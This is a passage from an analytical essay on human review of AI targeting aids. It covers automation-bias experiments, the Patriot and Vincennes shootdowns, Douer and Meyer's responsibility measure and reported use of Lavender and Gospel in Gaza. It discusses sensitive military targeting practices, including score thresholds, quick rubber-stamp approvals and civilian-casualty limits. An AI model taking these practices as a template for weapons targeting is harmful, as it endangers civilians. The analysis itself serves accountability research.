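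The cadets' 8% is not directly comparable with the 58% of Holbrook's students, because some cadets had already chosen the wrong answer and had nothing to change. If the cadets and the public did as well in these rounds as they had in practice, the cadets gave way in roughly 11% of real disagreements and the public in about 35%. These rates are still far below those in the drone simulation. A likely reason is that people could compare the aircraft with the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. The invented analyst had more time than either group but could not check the score against anything independent, so his situation is closer to the drone simulation.

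Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure appears to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, so it is probably not strong evidence of distrust. It covers 516 cadet rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of them, or 258, and cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of those, so many must have been right already.

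Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more distrustful of a system after it has failed, even if it is normally highly reliable. A unit could therefore abandon a useful tool after seeing it make one mistake, but keep trusting it if many mistakes go unnoticed. The West Point cadets disagreed on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed. Yet more of them than of the public found AI exciting, so enthusiasm for the technology need not mean trust in its answers.

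Advice can also change judgments that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a realistic command-and-control exercise. They then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a written dilemma. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again.

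The similar rates suggest that cadets were responding to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. But every cadet received advice, so we can't know how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The exercise included validating targets, which makes the setting more realistic than in the other experiments, although the dilemma was not a targeting decision.

### Patriot and Aegis

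The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot show how organisations can encourage different kinds of reliance on similar software. Both air-defence systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and have manual and automatic modes.

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the US Army favoured automation in its Patriot air-defence system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics later said training had emphasised rote drills over judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed its wrong identification. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, John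 Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The crews also had to deal with rare targets. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a threat, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its warnings would have been correct. Crews trained to react quickly and trust the system were badly prepared for such a high share of false alarms.

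The Navy tended to rely on people more than on automation. Several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it still told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

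In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had accepted wrong identifications, the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year before.

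Jeffrey Ding puts less emphasis on the operators in *Machine Failing* (2024). He uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. He also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision after running for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. The problem arose because the contractors did not know how the Army used their product, and more vigilant operators would not have solved it.

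The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of accidents, 15 years apart, on land and at sea and against different threats, and there is no count of the mistakes each approach prevented. It does suggest that systems labelled "human in the loop" can differ greatly in what the human has learned to do.

### Measures that change reliance

One possible remedy for anchoring is to ask for the operator's own judgment before showing the machine's. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn all did this, but many participants still deferred to the machine. None of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the measure helps. Holbrook and colleagues cite a related test by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced people's overtrust in AI during a healthy meal-planning task with measures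 that made them think more analytically. For targeting, Holbrook and colleagues suggest a compulsory period of deliberation, or advice that appears only on request.

The cost would be time. Five extra minutes a file would make the ten-minute reviews in the earlier city example half as long again.

Showing uncertainty is less demanding, but it works only if the uncertainty is accurate. In the aircraft experiments, participants were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. In the full nine-country sample, describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. The cadets, however, switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described this way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so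 the cadets were trusting a label unrelated to accuracy. They had no way to know that, just as an analyst who saw the confidence rating of the experimental Air Force program would have no way to know it was inflated. These experiments tested a general description of the adviser, not a separate estimate for each case, and they did not report how the description affected speed.

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer would give people time to look for a second source. The closest evidence comes from the nine-country experiment, where participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had tighter time limits or hid more of the aircraft, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, and participants didn't have a queue of cases to get through. With a limit of 30 files per analyst per shift, reviewing the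 loose list in the city example would take 224 shifts. An armed force would have to hire more analysts, wait longer or raise the threshold.

Lowrance and colleagues propose shortening the analysts' queue instead. A controller would compare the AI's confidence with the risk the commander is willing to accept, and let some detections skip the analysts' inspection. A person would still have to authorise every attack. Skipping inspection would save time when the confidence scores are reliable, but a wrong detection with a high score would also skip the check meant to catch it, as the Air Force program's errors might well have done. Lowrance and colleagues also recommend that analysts search some of the raw imagery without cues from the AI, to find targets it has missed. This is one of the few proposals aimed at errors of omission.

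Training on known failures has only indirect support, because the West Point study compared two groups of people and did not test a course. A short introduction to AI might even increase reliance, since in the nine-country results people with a little background switched more than people with none. New rules may not be enough either. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control of Patriot, but a crew still shot down the F-18.

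Operators also need practice without the machine. In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed after its autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the plane. Critics argued that automation had eroded pilots' skills. An analyst who has never assessed a file without a score may have no judgment of his own to compare with the score. Such practice takes staff away from normal work, and the studies of cadets don't measure how much practice operators would need.

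A second reviewer helps most when working independently. If each reviewer approves 20% of wrong recommendations, two independent reviewers would both approve only 4%. But if half of the first reviewer's mistaken approvals come from a faulty record that the second also relies on, both would approve about 11%. Two reviewers also take twice as long, and if each wrongly rejects 10% of correct recommendations, requiring both to approve would lose 19% of them. The experiments with students, cadets and the public tested people one at a time, so they don't provide real figures to replace these hypothetical ones. Several people using Aegis identified each aircraft, but those aboard the Vincennes were in the same fight and under the same warnings of an attack.

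## How much the human reviewer changes the outcome

Human review changes the outcome only if the reviewer sometimes rejects a recommendation. It makes a target list more accurate only if the reviewer rejects incorrect recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones.

In the city example, the strict threshold produced a list of 1,690 names, of which 1,200 were fighters and 490 were civilians. Suppose a reviewer checks each name against evidence the program never used, such as a current subscriber list or a source who knows the neighbourhood. She removes 80% of the civilians and, by mistake, 10% of the fighters. The list now has 1,080 fighters and 98 civilians, and its predictive value has risen from about 71% to about 92%. A colleague who sees only the program's own data can't tell the two groups apart and removes 5% of each. His list has 1,140 fighters and about 465 civilians, so its predictive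 value stays at about 71%.

The difference comes from a single ratio:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of correct marks kept ÷ share of false marks kept)

Before review, the odds that a name is correct are 1,200 to 490, or about 2.4 to 1. The reviewer with independent evidence keeps 90% of the correct marks and 20% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.5. Her colleague keeps 95% of both, which leaves the odds unchanged. He removes about 25 civilians from the list, but removing 5% of the names at random would have the same effect on average. A reviewer who removed 20% of the correct marks and only 10% of the false ones would lower the predictive value from about 71% to about 69%.

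Even the good review misses 120 fighters while sparing 392 civilians, or about 3.3 civilians spared for each fighter missed. A commander who considered missing a fighter more than 3.3 times as bad as approving an attack on a civilian would judge that the review made the outcome worse, even though it made the list much more accurate.

### Evidence the software has not already used

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a doctor who makes a diagnosis by combining an AI system's signal with her training and what she noticed during the consultation. The paper is partly about correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate.

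An analyst reviewing a target file can easily count the same evidence twice. A mark on the strict list means a 71% chance that the person is a fighter. Suppose the analyst then judges that the person's pattern of calls is three times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. If the calls came from a separate source, they would raise the chance to 88%. If the program used those calls to produce the mark, the 71% already includes them and should not change. An analyst who counts them twice will believe he has checked the mark, but he will be 17 percentage points too confident.

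A reviewer can sometimes improve on the software's output by interpreting the same data better. For example, an analyst may recognise a playground in an image where the model labelled only a large building. Reviewers can improve on the output more dependably when they have independent evidence, because they don't have to interpret the same data better than the software did.

Reviewers also see only the cases that the software passes on. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes this limit in hiring, where an AI ranking determines which applicants the selection meeting sees, and no person looks at anyone below the cut-off. The people harmed by a mistake may therefore be those nobody sees. With a target list, the situation is mostly reversed, because the civilians in danger are on the list and the 800 missed fighters are not. Software used to detect civilians near a target is more like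 the hiring case, because officers who review only its detections never check the buildings it reported as empty.

### What an override rate can show

An override is a decision that goes against the software's recommendation. An armed force can count overrides without knowing who was really a fighter, which makes override rates convenient to collect but also weak evidence of the quality of review. The reviewer with independent evidence rejects 512 of the 1,690 names, a rate of 30%. Someone who rejected 512 names at random would have the same rate but would leave about 342 civilians on the list instead of 98.

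A low rate is ambiguous too, since reviewers should rarely override software that is rarely wrong. It is more informative when combined with an estimate of how many marks are false. If 29% of the marks are false, as on the strict list, and reviewers override 5% of them, they can have caught at most 17% of the errors (5 ÷ 29). Even if every override was right, a quarter of the approved names still belong to civilians. This limit holds regardless of how long reviewers spent on a file or what they were thinking, and the share of errors they actually caught may be much lower.

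### Douer and Meyer's measure

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify the human's share of a joint decision. They call this share "causal responsibility", which corresponds to causal contribution as used here.

The measure rests on entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something before one learns the answer. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An event that happens 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses that it will happen is nearly always right. For a choice between two actions, one of which has probability *p*, the formula is:

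entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂ (1 − *p*)

Douer and Meyer ask how much uncertainty about the final action remains for someone who already knows what the machine produced:

human responsibility = uncertainty about the action once the machine's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the action beforehand

If the output settles what will happen, the result is 0. If it gives no clue, the result is 1.

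Suppose a system recommends attack in half of all cases, and an operator overrides a fixed share of its recommendations at random, whether they are to attack or not. The final action is still an attack half the time, so the uncertainty about it beforehand is one bit, whatever share the operator overrides.

| Share of recommendations overridden | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | about 0.08 |
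| 10% | about 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

The operator changed one case in ten, but the measure rises steeply to 0.47 because even a few unpredictable overrides make the outcome much harder to foresee. The value is therefore not the share of cases he decided.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that finds and classifies objects while a person authorises or stops each attack. In their model, the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of an object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signals. The person knows how reliable the machine is and combines the two sources optimally.

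Under these assumptions, the human share depends largely on whether the person or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Sensitivity measures this ability as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for a target and a non-target. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the human share falls below 20%. When it is less than a third of the person's, the share is close to 100%. If the two are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60%. If they are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%, because the person has little reason to change their mind in response to a poor machine.

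Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model's calculations support this when the machine is far better than its operator. They also expect future weapons to outperform people at distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but the model can't test this because the machine's ability is one of its assumptions. If a machine recognises vehicles well but fighters badly, the operator's knowledge of who is in the vehicle should still affect the outcome considerably. The model overstates the influence of an analyst who sees only the program's data, because it assumes he has a separate source of information.

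The model can give a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same score, because the same information flows between person and machine in both cases. But it does not account for time, and it is built on the assumption that the person always makes a decision. If an operator is distracted for ten seconds, a system that needs his approval will hold its fire, while one that he can only veto will attack.

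### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did and how they saw their own contribution. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played a quality-control worker who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Participants made 100 decisions with each of two systems and received feedback after every decision. Only the last 50 decisions with each system were scored.

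The less accurate system was right 69% of the time and the more accurate one 87%. The researchers varied how far the heights overlapped so that half the participants were about as accurate as the first system and half about as accurate as the second. A second experiment gave 30 students the harder version of the task and two highly sensitive systems. One of these systems used a much looser threshold than suited the participants' payoffs, so it caught nearly every defect, but only 51% of its red lights were correct.

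| Participant and system | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, less accurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low ability, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High ability, less accurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High ability, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: low ability, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: low ability, looser threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

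The model put the six conditions in nearly the right order, and the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98. But a high correlation does not require the values to be close, and the predictions ranged from 12% to 87% while the measurements ranged only from 43% to 85%.

The largest gap appeared when participants of low ability worked with the accurate system. They overestimated their own judgment and overrode the system too often, so a higher human share meant worse decisions in this condition. In the first experiment, the combined sensitivity of participant and system was 2.0, against 2.3 for the system alone, so participants would have done better by always following the system.

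The opposite happened in the simulated drone war by Holbrook and colleagues, where participants deferred to a robot that answered at random. The students at Tel Aviv could see the rectangle while they decided and learned at once whether they were right, while the drone participants had neither advantage. Even with this feedback, the students trusted an accurate system too little. As the model predicted, they relied much more on their own judgment when the looser threshold led to many false alarms. Analysts might respond to a loose target list by relying more on their own judgment too, but only if they found out how many of its marks were wrong.

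Participants' ratings of their own contribution correlated closely with the measured values (0.94), but depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. The "felt" scores came from three questions about using the system, relying on it and being able to manage without it. None concerned guilt or accountability. In a separate question, participants rated whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Low-ability participants in the first experiment gave this 4.3 out of 7 for the accurate system, although they had put their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and found a similar pattern, but the original scores are at least compatible with people thinking that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

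People who watch a decision may judge it differently from those who make it. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) put another 60 students in pairs, where one did the same kind of task while the other watched. Both groups broadly agreed on how much the person doing the task contributed. However, those doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limits, and the observers did not take enough account of what the system could do. An inquiry that questions only the operator, or only his superiors, could reflect either bias.

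People also don't always treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants each read one of three versions of a legal decision. As AI involvement increased across the versions, the average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. Between the last two versions, the AI's rating rose almost three times as much as the human's fell. Douer and Meyer's measure is a share, so it can't represent the human and the AI both becoming more responsible.

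All of this evidence comes from readers of a short story or students classifying rectangles. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer have since adapted the model to account for how a system's role is presented to its users. They tested it with 400 participants, but also in a signal-detection experiment.

### Good overrides, bad overrides and careful agreement

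The city example shows the measure's main weakness. The calculation covers all 100,000 residents and assumes that the army never attacks anyone the program did not mark.

| Reviewer | Names removed | Civilians left | Predictive value | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent evidence | 512 | 98 | 92% | 0.16 |
| Removes the same number at random | 512 | 342 | 71% | 0.16 |
| Removes 5% of each group | about 85 | about 465 | 71% | 0.04 |

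The measure can't distinguish between the reviewer who removed four-fifths of the civilians and the one who drew lots. It is based only on how far actions depart from the machine's output, and without data on who the people on the list really were, it can't show whether those departures were right.

An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the action perfectly. A conscientious analyst would also score 0 if he investigated every file for a month and agreed each time because the program happened to be right, even though he would have stopped a wrong attack if the program had recommended one. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful involvement requires some causal responsibility. This analyst is a counterexample if readiness to intervene counts as meaningful involvement.

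The objection applies to the measured version of the measure, which uses people's actual behaviour. The predicted version assumes a rational person who overrides only for good reasons, so it excludes random overrides and its value reflects information the person adds. The general definition also treats everything the machine observed and calculated as known, which the simple definition used in the table does not. A reviewer who followed a fixed rule based on the program's own data would therefore score 0, whatever the override rate. But any inconsistency, from fatigue or whim, would count as a human contribution.

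A score of 0 does not release anyone from a duty or from blame. Douer and Meyer use the example of an operator alone in a room who presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. He scores 0 because he has no other information. An analyst who has a full intelligence file but approves everything without reading it also scores 0, because he did not use what he had. Comparing the predicted and measured values can help separate these cases. If even an ideal reviewer with the same evidence would have contributed almost nothing, the fault lies in how the organisation designed the job, but if an ideal reviewer would have contributed a great deal, someone has to explain why the actual reviewer did not.

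### Judging a single approval

The measure is an average over many cases, but an inquiry usually concerns one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for a single past decision: the person's share of the information behind it, and how reasonable the action was given that information.

In the paper's example, one object in five is a real signal. The system reports a signal, which by itself implies a 72% probability that the object is real, but the person's own observation implies only 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%. The person rejects the alert, but the alert was correct. By the paper's formula, the person supplied 79% of the information, and the rejection was fully reasonable although it was wrong. An inquiry that looked only at the outcome would have judged the rejection unreasonable.

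The invented analyst had no observation of his own, so his share of the information was 0. The score for how reasonable his approval was depends on the values someone assigns to the outcomes. Suppose a name on the strict list has a 71% chance of being correct. If each right decision earns 10 points and each wrong one loses 10, approval is the better choice and scores 1. If attacking a civilian loses 50 points instead, approval scores about 0.04. The score also depends on the units, since dividing all the points by ten keeps their proportions the same but raises the score from 0.04 to about 0.73. An inquiry can use the formula to work out what follows from a given value for a civilian's life, but it has to choose and defend that value itself.

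### The records an armed force would need

To compute the human share, an armed force must record the machine's output and the final action for every case, including people the system did not mark. If it keeps only the target list, the machine's output is "attack" in every file and can't explain any differences in the final action. The human share then equals 1 for any reviewer who rejects even one name. The force also needs many cases from a period when the software, the threshold and the reviewers' habits stayed much the same. Douer and Meyer warn that learning and other changes over time make the result unreliable, and a software update halfway through would have the same effect.

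Predictive value before and after review is harder to measure, because investigators would have to find out who was a fighter among both the names reviewers removed and those they approved. They would have to use records other than those that produced the marks. To judge whether a reviewer had independent evidence, they would also need to know what was on the screen, which other sources the reviewer opened, and ideally what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

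A random sample would be enough. If investigators examined about 170 files from the strict list, they would probably find about 50 false marks. If the reviewer had removed 40 of them, the estimate would be 80%, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. But investigators would still have to establish the truth about 170 people during a war. An easier method is to mix old files with known answers into the reviewers' queue and count how many of the false ones they reject. This would also identify careful analysts who had so far had nothing to correct, as long as reviewers could not recognise the test files.

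## Gaza: approving lists of people marked by software

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that in October 2023, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants, and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

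+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the investigation with its sister publication, Local Call. The sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said.

### From a score to a house

The officers described three systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, Lavender marks people, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a marked person has come home. The table combines their accounts with a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished.

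| System | What it reportedly takes in | What it puts out | Who acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Intercepted communications, satellite images, social media, estimates from other programs | Locations of tunnels, rockets and other targets, including suspects' homes | An analyst vetted each proposal and a senior officer added it to the target bank |
| Lavender | Communication patterns, WhatsApp groups, changes of phone or address, names in Hamas files | A score for almost every resident and a list of those above the threshold | Officers, who at times checked only that the person was male |
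| Where's Daddy? | Names from lists such as Lavender's, and surveillance of those people | An alert when someone enters the family home | A targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing |

Lavender learns from data on people whom Israeli intelligence already regards as militants and searches for others who resemble them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Such a program is trained on examples of militants and a large population whose status nobody has checked, with no confirmed examples of civilians. One source told +972 Magazine that even Lavender's examples of militants included civil defence workers, so the program learned to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

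The officers said the software typically made mistakes by marking police officers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one, like the man in the invented case. Frequent changes of address also raised a person's score, although people move often in a war.

The Gospel mainly increased the supply of targets. In +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023), former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi says the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. This comparison probably exaggerates the software's effect, because the older targets came from long research and the newer ones may have involved much less.

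"Where's Daddy?" led from marking a person to attacking their household. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to load into the tracking systems. One said he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative when attacks slowed down.

### Twenty seconds a name

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B., a senior officer, said that this number was the peak and that it depended on the score threshold the army set. On days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also marked many police and civil defence workers.

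B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He confirmed that the target was a man, for instance by listening to the target's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch men whom the software had marked by mistake. B. described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or one working day for 26 people. The Post says reviewing a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. At five hours each, the full list would have taken all 300 soldiers in the army's target centre 77 eight-hour shifts. Analysts could have spent five hours on some names, but not on all 37,000 in the first weeks of the war.

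### What the 90% sample can show

If 90% of the marks across the whole list were correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. That is only about one in 600 of the non-militants among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, but it is a tenth of the list because non-militants vastly outnumber militants.

Checking a random sample of marked people gives an estimate of the list's predictive value. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list were wrongly marked. A larger sample would have narrowed this range but would not have solved the more serious problems.

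The result applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Suppose the list then had 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names, 60% of them correct. Only 76% of the full list would be correct, and it would contain 8,800 wrongly marked names instead of the 3,700 expected if 90% were correct.

The 90% accuracy rate may not have held at the peak. At that rate, Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The other 3,300 could have belonged to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered. Even then, Lavender would have had to mark every member of Hamas, unless Islamic Jihad had more than 3,300 members or the Israeli estimate was too low.

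The sample also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and also fought Israel. If they counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they recorded a mistake about a civilian as a correct identification. They may also have relied on the same faulty records as the program. Kingsley and colleagues at The New York Times (2024) report in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that six officers said the military's databases of suspects sometimes contained outdated data.

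Checking names would not catch errors that arose after a militant had been correctly listed. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

A sample of marked people gives no information about the militants Lavender missed or about how many civilians die in strikes on correctly marked people.

### Choices outside the software

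Most of the civilians at risk in these attacks were not on any list. A., an intelligence officer, gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each with one marked person and ten other civilians, 90% of the marks are correct and everyone inside dies. The attacks kill 90 militants, ten wrongly marked people and 1,000 others. With a perfect list, the army would have spared the ten houses without a militant, and so 110 of the 1,010 civilians. If it had then bombed ten other militants in similar homes instead, only ten fewer civilians would have died overall. Attacking the militants away from their families could have saved far more.

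According to the officers, the army chose to attack people at home because they were easiest to locate there. Its surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a house, whereas finding a fighter during military activity took more work. An army could have used Lavender's scores to decide whom to watch, without attacking family homes.

Commanders also set how many civilians officers could put at risk. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, sometimes risked five, and rarely risked ten or more. An order on 8 October limited the number of civilians endangered to 500 a day, but the leadership removed this limit two days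 later.

+972 Magazine's sources said the limit on expected civilian deaths was 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior militant. They also said the army several times approved strikes on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. These limits determined which of the marked houses officers could attack. B. said that when the limit fell to five for a time, attacks became very difficult because officers could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit again.

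Superiors also created demand for targets. Five officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that many staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. recalled being shouted at to bring more. A quota gives analysts a reason to accept doubtful names and commanders a reason to lower the threshold.

A casualty limit protects people only if officers know who is in the building. The military often estimated this from phone use in the surrounding district:

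estimated occupants = residents before the war × share of the district's residents who remained

The formula could underestimate how many people were in a building even when no one mistook a civilian for a militant. On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in Gaza City, where sixteen people had lived before the war. If a quarter of the district's residents had remained, the formula would have predicted four occupants. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

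### The military's account and what later reporting adds

In its response to the Guardian about the same allegations, the IDF said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Commanders must also assess each strike for proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

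The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 Magazine obtained footage in which he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and says that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Three people described Lavender's scores to the Post independently of the magazine's article, although anonymous sources for different outlets may be the same people.

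Kingsley's reporting supports part of the military's description. Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed suspects' phone numbers and home addresses. But three officers said that some units treated being listed as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. Other units required officers to overhear the person talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

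The Post found a similar decline in checks. The number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said some poorly trained colleagues used none. Another person confirmed that at times the only check was whether the target was male. These accounts support the claim that review was sometimes minimal, but not the claim that every officer spent 20 seconds on every name.

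Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the competing accounts partly agree. In both, software assembles information and people act on it. The accounts differ on what analysts did in between. The military's response mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Both could be accurate if commanders tolerated breaches of those directives. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

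Material from 2026 adds testimony and analysis but does not settle the disputed numbers. *Naza*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. Abraham also wrote the Lavender article, so the film is not fully independent confirmation. *IDF Vets*, a Common Dreams summary of new testimony in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about targets found by hand, reports that reservists with no intelligence background marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If this is right, the army could mark people carelessly without Lavender.

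### Did software or policy drive the killing?

Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, describes the Gospel as part of an "algorithmic intensification" of military killing. Others see policy as the main issue. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch calls the technology problematic but says that how armies use it depends on "human decisions". RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* goes further and argues that Israeli personnel approved every target knowing fully what they were doing. The Malaka house is evidence against the claim that they knew fully, but not against the claim that people approved the targets.

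The number of targets in successive Gaza wars provides a rough test. The totals come from +972 Magazine's article on the Gospel.

| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Kochavi's target machine was already running in 2021, but Israel attacked no more targets per day then than in 2008 or 2012, so the software did not produce the later pace without the policies of October 2023. Israel also reached that pace more than a week before the reported approval to adopt Lavender's lists, attacking 2,687 targets, or 537 a day, in the first five days of the 2023 war. About half were "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which intelligence sources said the army bombed to put pressure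 on civilians.

Officers ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 they used up much of the existing target bank within days, but attacks still averaged about 410 a day over the next 30 days, so they needed new targets. Some came from broadening the definition of a target, but the army still had to find tens of thousands of junior militants, and it automated that work. The figures are consistent with policy having set the initial pace of the bombing and software having helped to sustain it, but they can't prove this because the military may not have counted targets in the same way each time.

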